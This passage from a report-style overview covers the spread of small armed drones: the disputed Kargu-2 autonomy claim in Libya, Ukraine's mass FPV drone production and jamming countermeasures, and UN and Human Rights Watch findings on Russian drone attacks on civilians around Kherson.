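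DJI's argument for the change has some force in peacetime. The company described geofencing as an educational tool that no regulator had made compulsory in more than a decade, and pointed out that rescue teams with official permission to fly still had to wait for DJI to unlock their drones. Regulators had preferred Remote ID, a signal that works like a number plate and lets the authorities identify a drone. Remote ID helps police find a reckless hobbyist but does not protect people in a town under attack. Some limits apparently remain in DJI's software, because in October 2026 the company warned of a pirated copy of its app that removes flight bans (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*).

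### The Kargu-2 in Libya

People piloted all of these drones, and Rassler found no case in which Islamic State had used an autonomous or pre-programmed one. The first widely reported allegation of a self-targeting drone attacking people came from Libya and concerned the Kargu-2, a small military drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It circles over an area, then dives on a target and explodes.

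In March 2020 Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, launched an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar, an eastern commander who had besieged Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo for the Security Council, reported that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by large armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity", and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

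The passage leaves open whether an autonomous attack took place. Because of the word "or", the first sentence would be accurate even if crews flying the large drones by remote control had made every strike. The phrase about data connectivity could equally describe last-mile guidance that continues without a radio link. Only the word "find" clearly implies that the software looked for targets itself, and the Panel used it to describe a capability. The Panel did not describe a particular strike, name a victim or offer evidence that anyone had switched on an autonomous mode. The Independent noted that the Panel did not say whether anyone had died.

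The Panel had firmer evidence on whether Turkey had broken the arms embargo. A table in its report lists the Kargu-2 among Turkish transfers, with 27 May 2020 as the date of identification, and investigators had found the remains of one in Libya. The table also includes a Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon that selects its own targets, but the Panel did not say who had supplied it or whether anyone had fired it. If someone had, the Kargu-2 might not have been the first autonomous weapon used even in that campaign.

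STM denied the allegation, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an attack required "a manual operator pressing a button", according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an obvious interest in denying the allegation. Demir was also describing Turkish procedure, and it was unclear whether Turkish or Libyan personnel had launched the drones.

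The company's marketing doesn't settle the matter either. In 2025 STM called a newer Kargu "fully autonomous" and, in the same statement, described a test strike "under operator control". Manufacturers use "autonomous" for anything from holding a steady course to choosing a target. STM has continued to sell the Kargu since the allegation. In an announcement reported in January 2026, it said it would supply the drone to a NATO and EU member state, and mentioned customers in 15 countries.

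### Why people call it the first case, and what would settle it

Journalists found the passage in the Panel's 548-page report about two months after publication. Al-Monitor (2021) wrote that the incident, "if confirmed", would be the first battlefield use of killer robots. Other outlets went further. Live Science's headline, *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, mentioned deaths that the Panel had not reported. Later accounts have often dropped the "may".

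The claim has lasted partly because it came from UN investigators, who stated it as fact and used the term diplomats use in the treaty talks. It is also hard to disprove, because the Panel did not publish the evidence behind its description and Turkey cited procedures in its denials but produced no records. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for students of the law of armed conflict, pairs the UN passage with a press analysis of how little the passage establishes.

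The Panel published none of the evidence that could have shown whether the drone chose its own target. The best evidence would have been the drone's log or a recording from the operator's control unit, showing which mode was active and whether anyone had selected the target. Failing that, an investigator would want wreckage from a dated strike with known victims, the software version on that drone, and the crew's testimony about their orders. A radio record showing that no signal reached the drone would help, but it could not distinguish self-targeting from last-mile guidance. The Panel's text supports at most that a drone which may have been able to choose targets was in Libya during the fighting, and that the Panel believed someone had used it that way. Better evidence of self-targeting in war dates from 2024 onwards.

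Even if proved, the case would have raised different legal questions from the attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets, so the main question would have been whether the software could recognise a surrender. Supply convoys may also have civilian drivers.

### What governments concluded by 2021

Governments mostly treated small armed drones and autonomy as separate problems. They saw the drones as a terrorist threat, to be met with jammers, nets and police work. The Pentagon started a $700 million programme to counter them after the Mosul fighting. The Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* described how states newly threatened by "terrorist drones" were developing tactics to stop them. Diplomats in Geneva discussed autonomy as an emerging technology under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of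 arms.

The UN Security Council treated drones as a counter-terrorism problem. In resolution 2370, of August 2017, it condemned the flow of weapons, including drones and their components, to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their associates, and called on governments to keep weapons from terrorists. In resolution 2617, of December 2021, it expressed concern that terrorists were increasingly misusing drones. In 2023 its Counter-Terrorism Committee adopted the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles, which advise governments on how to prevent and respond to terrorist use of drones. The principles are not binding and place no duty on the companies that make or sell drones.

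The Council's guidance also covers only drone use by terrorists, a label on which governments often disagree, and does not restrict national armies. By 2017 Iraqi forces had copied Islamic State's method and were dropping munitions from quadcopters. Only the ordinary law of armed conflict limited how an army could use such aircraft, even if it bought thousands.

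## Small drones become a mass weapon in Ukraine, 2022 to 2024

The Ukrainian defence ministry bought thousands of FPV drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and Russia bought nearly as many. In two years, armed racing drones went from something volunteers improvised to a munition that both armies ordered in bulk and used up like artillery shells.

Both armies already had experience with small drones in 2022. Ukrainian soldiers had used them to find targets and correct artillery fire since 2014, and to drop explosives since 2015, according to *Game of drones* (2025) by the Warsaw think tank OSW. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, dates both armies' first use of FPV drones to late 2022 and considers the drones indispensable to both by 2023. Ukraine turned to them largely because it was short of shells, and *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), from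 the country's National Security and Defense Council, presents them as its answer to the artillery shortage of 2023.

At first the state left much of the cost to others. Volunteers raised money from the public, and small workshops, many of them in people's homes, assembled the drones. Russian missiles could not easily destroy production spread across so many sites, and workshops could build what particular units asked for, but quality varied enormously. The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military that Ukraine set up in June 2024, were still flying more than 250 different models in 2025. The ministry introduced certification rules in December 2024, which slowed deliveries and, in OSW's view, gave officials new opportunities for corruption. Six months later the ministry launched an online marketplace where brigades order FPV drones directly from approved manufacturers.

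Russia created its Rubikon centre in 2024 to develop drone tactics and spread them through the army, and later formed its own branch of drone troops. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said the branch had 80,000 people and that Russia planned to double it in 2026 (Ukrinform, *Syrskyi*). The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) describes a Russian national project to train a million drone specialists and teach about drones in three-quarters of schools by 2030.

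### What an FPV drone costs

A $400 FPV drone destroyed a Russian Mi-28 helicopter worth $19 million, according to *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026). A Western-made 155 mm artillery shell costs several thousand dollars, and a Javelin anti-tank missile costs about $100,000 or more. Air-defence missiles cost from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars each, according to *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, which draws on 38 interviews.

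Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) put the materials for one FPV flight at about $500 and a mortar shell at under $100. Most of the team's flights went to targets that a mortar or a reusable drone had already hit, and Jajcay could not remember a flight to a target beyond mortar range.

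Failed flights raise the cost of each hit. About 43 per cent of the team's flights hit their target, so each hit cost roughly $1,160. That is still cheap for attacking a tank or a moving car, which a mortar crew would struggle to hit. The low price also changes what a soldier might attack. A commander would be unlikely to use a Javelin on one person on a bicycle, but a unit with crates of $500 drones does not have the same financial reason to hold back.

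### How many drones

Published totals are hard to compare because some count purchases and others count output or factory capacity, and several combine FPV drones with all other types. Russia publishes little, so most estimates of its output come from Ukrainian officials. *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) gives an estimate by the Ukrainian General Staff, and *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (Romanenko, 2026) gives a slightly higher one that Syrskyi attributed to military intelligence.

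| Year | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 drones made (Molloy) | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | Ministry bought thousands of FPV drones | About 140,000 drones of all types delivered (President Putin) |
| 2024 | Ministry bought 1.5 million FPV drones | Nearly 1.4 million drones of all types planned (President Putin) |
| 2025 | Capacity for 4.5 million FPV drones (defence ministry); nearly 3 million made (Institute for the Study of War) | About 2 million FPV drones made (Institute for the Study of War); about 4 million implied by the Ukrainian General Staff |
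| 2026 | Capacity for more than 8 million FPV drones (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine) | 7.3 million FPV drones planned (Syrskyi) |

The Ukrainian figure for 2023 covers only the drones the ministry bought. Volunteers supplied much of the front that year, so soldiers must have had many more.

Sources use the figure of 4.5 million drones for 2025 in different ways. The ministry gave it as the industry's capacity for FPV drones, Molloy reports it as the number made, and OSW expected a total of more than 4.5 million drones of all types, including just over 2 million FPV drones. The Institute for the Study of War's figure of nearly 3 million is probably closest to the number soldiers received.

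The latest figures, from 2026, show another steep rise but give no reliable total for FPV drones. In the first half of the year the ministry's procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias, about $8 billion at 2025 exchange rates and twice as much as a year earlier, with the largest share going to FPV drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026). By 11 October the agency's FPV contracts for the year were 54 per cent above those for the whole of 2025, and FPV deliveries had grown almost 3.7 times, according to h.ua's *Міноборони* (2026), a summary of a ministry announcement. That ratio presumably covers only the agency's own deliveries, because applying it to all 3 million drones of 2025 would mean Ukraine had received 11 million FPV drones in under ten months, more than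 its factories can make in a year. Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, but those figures cover drones in general.

The two estimates of Russian output in 2025 differ by a factor of two. The General Staff said in April 2026 that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones that year, 3 million more than the year before, which implies about 4 million in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War's figure of 2 million comes from a production target that Ukrainian intelligence reported. All of these estimates depend on one side's intelligence about the other, and Ukrainian commanders asking allies for help have some reason to stress how much Russia is building. The order of magnitude is more reliable, as European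 Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) already put production in the low millions a year for each side by June 2025.

Soldiers used up the drones almost as fast as factories made them. Molloy reports that Ukraine's monthly use rose from about 10,000 in 2024 to more than 200,000 in 2025. The 2024 number can hardly be an average for the year, since the ministry bought 1.5 million FPV drones that year. The 2025 number is consistent with the production figures. Even so, OSW estimated that a brigade was using several hundred FPV drones a month when it needed about 2,500.

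### Why most flights fail

Jajcay's statistics on the team's flights are among the most detailed published. The 43 per cent counted as successes were flights in which the drone hit the right target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent, and in about 10 per cent the drone hit but did not explode. Jamming by the team's own side caused about 3 per cent of flights to fail, and interference from other drones caused at least another 3 per cent. The remaining tenth or so failed for other reasons, including flat batteries, missed targets and crashes into trees and power lines.

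These percentages leave out the drones, about a quarter, that could not take off because of a technical fault. The team also turned down requests because of weather, interference or technical problems, and if those count as failures, the success rate drops to between 20 and 30 per cent. Few of the drones had cameras that worked in the dark, which lasts 14 hours a day in a Ukrainian winter.

One team in one sector does not represent a whole army, but wider estimates do not show drones performing much better. OSW cites figures showing that the accuracy of Ukrainian drones rose from 30 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent two years later, but also that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes still failed to destroy the target. These figures are compatible because a drone can hit an armoured vehicle without disabling it. One estimate for 2024, that jammers neutralised up to 75 per cent of all drones on both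 sides, is far above Jajcay's 31 per cent. Part of the gap may come from what each figure counts, since Jajcay's team often did not fly when it knew that jammers were working.

All these rates come from attacks on soldiers, who have armour, trenches and often a portable jammer. Civilians in a family car have none of these, so the hit rate against them may be much higher, though nobody seems to have measured it.

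### Jammers, cables and software

An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits radio noise on the same frequencies, and when the noise is stronger than the signal, the drone stops responding or the pilot loses the picture. The link is weakest as the drone closes on its target, because it is then far from its pilot and often close to the enemy's jammer. As it descends, hills and buildings can also block the signal, even without jamming. Jajcay describes pilots who aimed the drone, lost contact and hoped that momentum would carry it the rest of the way.

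One response to jamming was to control drones without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, much as older wire-guided anti-tank missiles trailed a wire, and commands and video travel through it. Jammers have no effect on this link, the picture stays sharp until impact, and the pilot can follow a target behind a hill or into a building.

Accounts differ on who first had fibre-optic drones. OSW writes that Ukrainian forces had them in 2023 but dropped the idea in favour of guidance software, and one of Molloy's interviewees claimed to have built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov documented a Russian one at the front on 7 March 2024. Russia used them in large numbers from early 2025, when they helped drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine received its first deliveries that April.

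The cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and is less agile, and the cable can snag on trees. In mid-2025 a drone with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model. Ukrainian forces adopted fibre-optic drones despite these drawbacks, even though about 90 per cent of the fibre on the market came from China. By September 2026 fibre-optic models made up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine’s National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). They also accounted for 231 of the 650 drone systems that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence had approved so far that year, according to its *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026).

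Defenders have to physically hit a fibre-optic drone to stop it. Ukrainian forces hit nearly 125,000 Russian multirotor drones of all kinds between January and late October 2026, according to *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026). Russia planned to build more than 7 million FPV drones that year.

The other answer was last-mile guidance software, which lets a drone fly the last few hundred metres without a radio link and so helps if the link usually fails there. If the software had saved half of the flights that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming, and every one of those had hit, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to about 58 per cent with the same number of drones and pilots. Software also adds no cable to carry or snag. Ukraine, short of soldiers, also had reason to want drones that demand less of their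 pilots, because an official training course takes about five weeks and proficiency can take months. In 2025 OSW still thought the technology needed more work before wide use, partly because the drones' cameras sent images too poor for reliable recognition.

A pilot flying a drone by cable can still see the person at the bus stop and turn away, which is no longer possible once a drone with last-mile guidance loses its link. But jammers don't work against drones on a cable. They stop any radio-controlled drone within reach, so they protect civilians on a bus as well as soldiers in an army truck.

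### Twenty more kilometres

*Deadly Drones* recorded that by spring 2025 the strip beyond the front line threatened by short-range drones had deepened from about 10 to about 30 km. Fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 km in January 2026, and Molloy cites later reports of 40 to 50 km, with Russia trying to reach 65 km. Russian forces have also used larger drones to carry FPV drones closer to their targets. The Institute for the Study of War attributes an October 2025 strike on a dormitory in Kharkiv, more than 35 km from the front, to this method.

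A simple calculation gives an idea of the area involved. Take 1,000 km of front and look at one side of it.

- At a range of 10 km, drones can reach 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 square kilometres.
- At 30 km, they can reach 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 square kilometres.
- The extra 20 km therefore exposes a further 20,000 square kilometres, about the area of Slovenia.

The real front is longer, at more than 1,200 km by OSW's figure, which would make the extra area 24,000 square kilometres. Drones flying the other way expose a similar area on the opposite side. Pilots usually sit some distance behind their own front line, which shortens their reach beyond it, but this reduces the old and new ranges equally, so the extra area stays the same. The calculation also treats every square kilometre alike, which is a bigger simplification. According to the Institute for the Study of War, drones are dense enough to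 threaten anything that moves within 15 to 20 km of the front, and beyond that the danger is mainly on roads.

Reliable counts of the people still living in this strip are scarce. Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 70 people per square kilometre. If only 10 per square kilometre remained, the additional 20,000 square kilometres would hold 200,000 people. The area includes towns as well as farmland, and residents share the roads with army supply vehicles.

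Those who remain are older than the general population. HRMMU found that many older people stay because they have little money, cannot move easily or are attached to their land. Their carers, usually women, often stay with them. Fewer children remain because authorities have ordered families with children to leave many front-line communities. As drones fly farther, residents can face danger driving to a shop or hospital that was out of range a year earlier.

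### Production and know-how spread abroad

Jajcay advised NATO armies against buying FPV drones and recommended mortars, or better-made loitering munitions for the rare precision strike. European governments have mostly backed drones instead. Chiu reported that Germany paid for 50,000 drones for Ukraine from the company that made the $400 drone. Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine on using battlefield data to develop drone swarms, and a joint drone alliance between the European Union and Ukraine began work in September 2026, according to Powers (2026) in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. China's army has added FPV drones to its combat training.

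Molloy counts 118 countries with armed military drones, up from three in 2010 and more than 40 in 2024. The jump since 2024 is probably due as much to a change of definition as to new buyers, and the total does not show how many countries have FPV drones. Reports of particular attacks are better evidence. In February 2025 JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, carried out its first FPV strike, on the town of Djibo in Burkina Faso. M23, a Rwandan-backed rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, has used fibre-optic FPV drones in South Kivu. By August 2025, about a year and a half after Beskrestnov's discovery in Ukraine, a trade publication was reporting fibre-optic FPV drones on African battlefields.

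How M23 acquired its drones is unclear. Some groups may have learned from online videos or earlier jihadist pilots rather than from anyone who fought in Ukraine. On 28 January 2026, Islamic State attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, with one-way drones that may have been FPV models. Around the same time, the Nigerian group Boko Haram displayed a small Chinese FPV quadcopter that sells online for less than $100. The Institute for the Study of War had not yet seen evidence that the group had used it in combat.

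## Attacks on civilians along Ukraine's front line, 2024 to 2026

Civilian casualties from short-range drones in Ukraine doubled in July 2024 and kept rising. Over the following year, the UN's HRMMU counted casualties along the whole front, while the UN Commission of Inquiry and Human Rights Watch focused their investigations on Kherson, a southern city that Ukraine retook in November 2022. Russian troops withdrew only to the opposite bank of the Dnipro, so the front line has run along the city's waterfront ever since.

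### Cars, buses and people on foot

HRMMU verified 3,030 casualties up to April 2025, of which 2,687 were in territory the Ukrainian government controlled. *Deadly Drones* breaks down about half of those by what the victims were doing.

| Victims | Killed | Injured | Men as a share of the casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| In private cars | 81 | 328 | 72% |
| On buses | 18 | 141 | 42% |
| On foot, bicycle or moped | 83 | 638 | 72% |
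| Ambulance and emergency crews | 2 | 34 | 72% |

The low share of men among bus casualties fits HRMMU's suspicion that pilots were taking unknown men for soldiers, because a pilot can pick out a man on a bicycle but not one passenger inside a bus. Another possible reason is that women ride buses more. One attack strongly affects the bus figures: on 23 April 2025 a drone hit a shuttle taking workers to a mining plant in Marhanets, in Dnipropetrovsk region, killing ten people and injuring 57. Even without that attack, men make up less than half of the bus casualties.

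The casualties in cars and buses came from at least 237 attacks on vehicles that showed no sign of military use. In footage that Russian channels posted from Kherson, pilots scan a wide area, pick a clearly visible moving car, follow it and strike. Some appear to have attacked the first vehicle they saw. In other clips, a drone follows a bus along its usual route and drops a munition through the ventilation window in the roof, so the pilot must have been able to see that the target was a bus.

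Some victims tried to show the pilot that they were civilians. In October 2024 a 68-year-old man was driving home from buying vegetables in Antonivka, a settlement beside Kherson, when he noticed a drone following his car. He stopped and got out. He told HRMMU that he pulled at his grey hair to show his age, then raised his hands to show that he had no weapon, and the pilot dropped a shell on him. The same month a drone wounded a couple in their sixties who were gathering hay in Kharkiv region, then dropped a second munition as they lay on the ground. A second strike is hard to explain as a mistake, because the pilot has had time to watch the victim fall. The couple survived, as did a man in the same region who played dead while a drone hovered above him.

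Captions on the videos are unreliable evidence of whom a drone hit. A local official told HRMMU that a drone killed a 71-year-old man walking down a street in Antonivka, and that Telegram channels then published the video and called him a Ukrainian soldier.

Ambulances in Ukraine carry distinctive emblems that a pilot with a live picture should easily recognise. HRMMU documented at least 29 attacks on ambulances and emergency crews. Residents said drones were increasingly attacking medics at the site of an earlier strike. In Antonivka on 28 October 2024, a drone killed one paramedic and severely injured a second paramedic and the driver while medics were treating three people whom another drone had injured the day before. In August 2026 an FPV drone hit rescuers in Kramatorsk, in Donetsk region, in what The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 4 injure 95 across Ukraine* (2026) called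 a "double tap".

Attacks on ambulances also harm people elsewhere, because crews reach the wounded late or not at all and hospitals near the front have fewer vehicles. Attacks on aid vehicles stop deliveries. On 14 August 2024 a drone dropped several munitions on a marked water truck in Kherson and killed two men working for an aid organisation, which then suspended its deliveries of water, bread and gas to the area. Drivers stopped taking bread to some villages.

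Kherson region accounted for 1,660 casualties, or 62 per cent of the 2,687 in government-held territory and 55 per cent of the 3,030 total, which includes occupied areas. Almost half of the Kherson casualties, 792, occurred between January 2024 and April 2025 in two places on the river, Antonivka and Kherson city's Dniprovskyi district. HRMMU also found rising casualties in other front-line regions.

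HRMMU concluded that pilots had "routinely attacked civilians" and had at least failed to distinguish them from military targets or to check targets carefully enough. It judged that some attacks appeared deliberate, which would make them war crimes. It urged both armies to train pilots in the law, review each drone operation and prosecute those responsible, including commanders.

### Kherson's "red zone"

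*They are hunting us*, published by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine in May 2025, covers only Kherson and the Ukrainian-held side of the river. Investigators interviewed 91 people (43 women and 48 men), including victims, witnesses, officials, medical staff and aid workers. They examined more than 300 public videos of attacks and geolocated 124 by matching the footage to an exact place. They also read more than 600 Telegram posts and collected death certificates and medical reports.

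The investigators then traced and interviewed some of the people in the videos. A woman from Kherson told them that she was driving through Antonivka with her 60-year-old husband in September 2024 when a drone hit the car. He died and she lost an eye. A Telegram channel posted the drone's footage of the strike on 2 September. HRMMU, another UN body, documented what is evidently the same attack and identified the dead man as a doctor.

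The Commission found that drones had struck civilians since July 2024 in Kherson city and 16 other places along more than 100 km of riverbank. Most attacks took place in daylight. In the incidents it investigated, the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the place and time of the strike. Pilots mostly flew commercial quadcopters, many made by DJI, which they had adapted to drop explosives. They occasionally used drones that explode on impact, including the Russian VT-40. Some pilots waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before releasing the munition, which probably made the blast deadlier.

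Several Russian Telegram channels published the footage, often with music and in the style of a video game. The most active had more than 50,000 subscribers and had registered with the Russian state media regulator, as the law requires of channels that size. It had posted videos and threats almost daily since the end of August 2024. Many posts were titled "Kherson. Red zone", and some included a map with about 45 square kilometres coloured red. A post of 6 October 2024 told residents that destroying "any transport" in the zone was a primary objective. Other posts singled out taxi drivers.

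Human Rights Watch investigated the same part of Kherson for its report *Hunted From Above* (2025). Its researchers interviewed 36 people, analysed 83 videos from Telegram channels linked to the Russian military, and documented at least 45 attacks, mostly in Antonivka and the Dniprovskyi district. They concluded that Russian forces had attacked civilians deliberately or recklessly, and that the attacks were war crimes and might also be crimes against humanity.

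All three investigations relied partly on footage that Russian channels chose to publish. A clear clip can still show what the pilot saw in a particular strike, but nobody can tell from selected footage how often pilots looked at a civilian and turned away, or how many strikes hit soldiers. The governor of Kherson region, Oleksandr Prokudin, counted about 3,300 Russian drone attacks over thirty days in the summer of 2024, which killed seven people and injured 112. That is roughly one casualty for every 28 attacks. The other attacks may have missed, damaged property or had military targets.

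Official Ukrainian casualty figures seem broadly reliable here. Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured by drones in the two riverside districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. HRMMU verified a total of 179 killed and 1,481 injured across the whole region over a longer period that ended in April 2025.

### From single strikes to a crime against humanity

To find that an attack was a war crime, the Commission had to show that the pilot meant to hit civilians. It relied on evidence that pilots could see their targets through live cameras, in daylight, that the targets were visibly civilian, and that drones chased people before striking. It concluded that this evidence left "no doubt" about intent. It classed publishing videos of people being killed and injured as a separate war crime, outrages upon personal dignity.

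To establish murder as a crime against humanity, the Commission also had to show a wider pattern of attacks and a policy behind it. It found the attacks widespread because of the number of victims and the length of riverbank they covered, and systematic because pilots had repeated the same conduct by the same methods for more than ten months, often several times a day.

That left the policy, which is the most contestable step. The Commission did not cite an order to attack civilians. It inferred a policy from several facts together:

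- the attacks followed a regular pattern, which implied planning and direction;
- someone had supplied pilots, drones and munitions for them month after month;
- the videos could only have come from the drones' own feeds, and channels with apparent links to the units published them with encouragement;
- the Commission knew of no step by the Russian authorities to stop either the attacks or the posts.

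From these it concluded that Russian authorities had committed murder as part of a "coordinated state policy".

Drone units across the river received a steady supply of munitions even after their attacks on buses were public knowledge. This is difficult to reconcile with mere neglect, because any commander who kept sending drones by then knew what the pilots were doing with them. It is possible that the teams instead competed for kills and online attention while their commanders looked away. In that case each deliberate strike would still be a war crime, but a policy would be harder to prove, because the Elements of Crimes, the text that guides judges at the International Criminal Court, does not allow a court to infer a policy solely from a government's failure to act. The Commission's argument, however, does not depend on inaction alone.

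HRMMU, which published its findings a month later, was more cautious. It described the attacks in some areas as "consistent with a policy" of targeting any vehicle or person in a given zone, but said it could not verify who ran the Telegram channels, whether they were affiliated with the army, or whether their threats reflected official policy. The Commission had stronger evidence of a link to the army. Posts on the channels named units of Russia's 18th Combined Arms Army and its "Dnepr" group of forces as responsible for many of the attacks, and investigators confirmed that both were operating in the region and identified some of their commanders. Prosecutors would still have to connect a particular commander to particular strikes.

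The Commission also found that the primary purpose of the attacks and threats was to spread terror among civilians, which Additional Protocol I prohibits. Its strongest evidence was the channels' own words, including one channel's profile, where its stated purpose is to instil fear in the Kherson area.

### Driving people from the river

By early 2025 everyday life in the riverside settlements had largely broken down. Residents checked the sky before leaving home, went out on cloudy days and walked under trees. Buses and then taxis stopped serving the most dangerous streets, so people had to walk long distances in the open. Many areas had no electricity, gas, heating or water because repair crews could not work safely. In December 2024 a drone killed a 67-year-old man with a bicycle about 100 metres from his house in Antonivka. His wife told the Commission that she stayed with his body from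 9.30 a.m. until 4 p.m., when morgue workers could reach them. At least twice she had to run to a neighbour's house as more drones approached.

Thousands of people left. Telegram channels had been urging them to go since August 2024. In September, when the trees still gave people some cover, one post advised them to "get out of the city before the leaves fall".

Coercion, even without physical removal, is enough for forcible transfer if it leaves people no real choice but to leave a place where they were living lawfully. In May 2025 the Commission said only that Russian forces "may have committed" this crime against humanity. One difficulty in attributing departures to drones is that Russian artillery was shelling the same settlements, so some residents would probably have left anyway.

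In its October 2025 report to the UN General Assembly, the Commission went further and concluded that Russian forces had committed both murder and forcible transfer as crimes against humanity. By then it had found the same pattern along more than 300 km of the river's right bank, in Kherson, Dnipropetrovsk and Mykolaiv regions. The longer stretch of river strengthened the case, because the same conduct by pilots so far apart is harder to attribute to a few undisciplined crews.

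### The monthly count to October 2026

Short-range drones killed 226 civilians and injured 1,528 in 2024, according to HRMMU figures in *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026). In 2025 they killed 580 and injured 3,295, a 121 per cent increase in casualties. Their share of civilian casualties from all weapons rose from about 16 to 26 per cent.

Each cell in the table shows people killed, then people injured. The figures for December 2025 and for February to June and October 2026 come from HRMMU's monthly updates, *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*. The July figures are HRMMU's as given in Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). The September figures come from EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026), which gives short-range drone casualties as a single number.

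| Month | Short-range drones | Missiles and long-range drones | All weapons | Short-range drones' share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 58 / 256 | 34 / 308 | 157 / 888 | 30% |
| February 2026 | 52 / 222 | 60 / 276 | 188 / 757 | 29% |
| March 2026 | 66 / 369 | 61 / 448 | 211 / 1,206 | 31% |
| April 2026 | 80 / 481 | 84 / 628 | 238 / 1,404 | 34% |
| May 2026 | 64 / 539 | 115 / 803 | 274 / 1,763 | 30% |
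| June 2026 | 89 / 588 | 126 / 907 | 293 / 1,990 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 / 710 | 183 / 967 | 437 / 2,610 | 27% |
| September 2026 | 562 casualties | 165 / 1,119 | 328 / 2,105 | 23% |
| October 2026 | 68 / 380 | 177 / 1,108 | 372 / 1,981 | 19% |

These are the figures HRMMU first published for each month, and it usually raises them as it verifies more cases. The March death toll, for example, had risen from 211 to 216 a month later.

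Civilian casualties from short-range drones set a new monthly record in April, May, June and July 2026. *Russia's short-range drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* (The Kyiv Independent, 2025) reports that the drones killed 42 people and injured 283 in April 2025, a record month at the time. The toll in July 2026 was two and a half times as high. *Drone and Missile Attacks* (Dengi.ua, 2026) gives UN figures of 418 killed and 2,437 injured for the first six months of 2026. Adding July, September and October brings the year's casualties to 4,686, excluding August, compared with 3,875 in all of 2025.

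Short-range drones are the main danger near the front, but they do not cause most civilian casualties in Ukraine. In every month shown from February onwards, missiles and long-range drones killed or injured more people, mostly in cities such as Kyiv and Dnipro. Short-range drones' share of casualties has fallen since April, partly because missile, long-range drone and glide bomb attacks surged. On 2 November 2026 bombs hit a school in Komyshuvakha, in the south-east, where civilians had gathered to receive aid. Ukrainian authorities reported 72 deaths, and HRMMU has confirmed that dozens of the dead were civilians (*In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks*, 2026). By comparison, short-range drones killed 68 civilians in all of October.

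Drones also kill a smaller share of the civilians they hit than glide bombs do. About 15 per cent of civilians hit by drones in 2025 died, compared with 22 per cent of those hit by glide bombs in October 2026. People more often survive a grenade-sized munition, many with amputations and other lasting injuries, so a count of deaths alone would miss most of the harm.

Older people accounted for half of the civilians killed near the front in March 2026 and 40 per cent of those injured. Danielle Bell, who heads HRMMU, said drones had attacked some of them as they went to collect their pensions or worked in their gardens.

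Casualties from short-range drones fell by almost half between July and October. The decline was steepest around Kherson. All weapons together killed or injured 458 people in Kherson in July and 111 in the whole region in October. HRMMU thought the drop there might be partly due to a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, an occupied town across the river.

The monthly totals do not show whether a pilot or software chose each victim, a question raised about a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. For the earlier attacks in Kherson, the videos and the way drones pursued people clearly indicate that pilots chose the victims.

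### Russian allegations and strikes in occupied territory

Russia denies that its forces target civilians and accuses Ukraine of the same conduct. It does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions about the drone attacks. The Commission examined Russian claims that Ukrainian drones had hit civilians in the occupied part of Kherson region, but could not corroborate them because the Russian authorities gave it neither access nor information. In October 2025 the Commission reported again that it had been unable to complete this part of its work.

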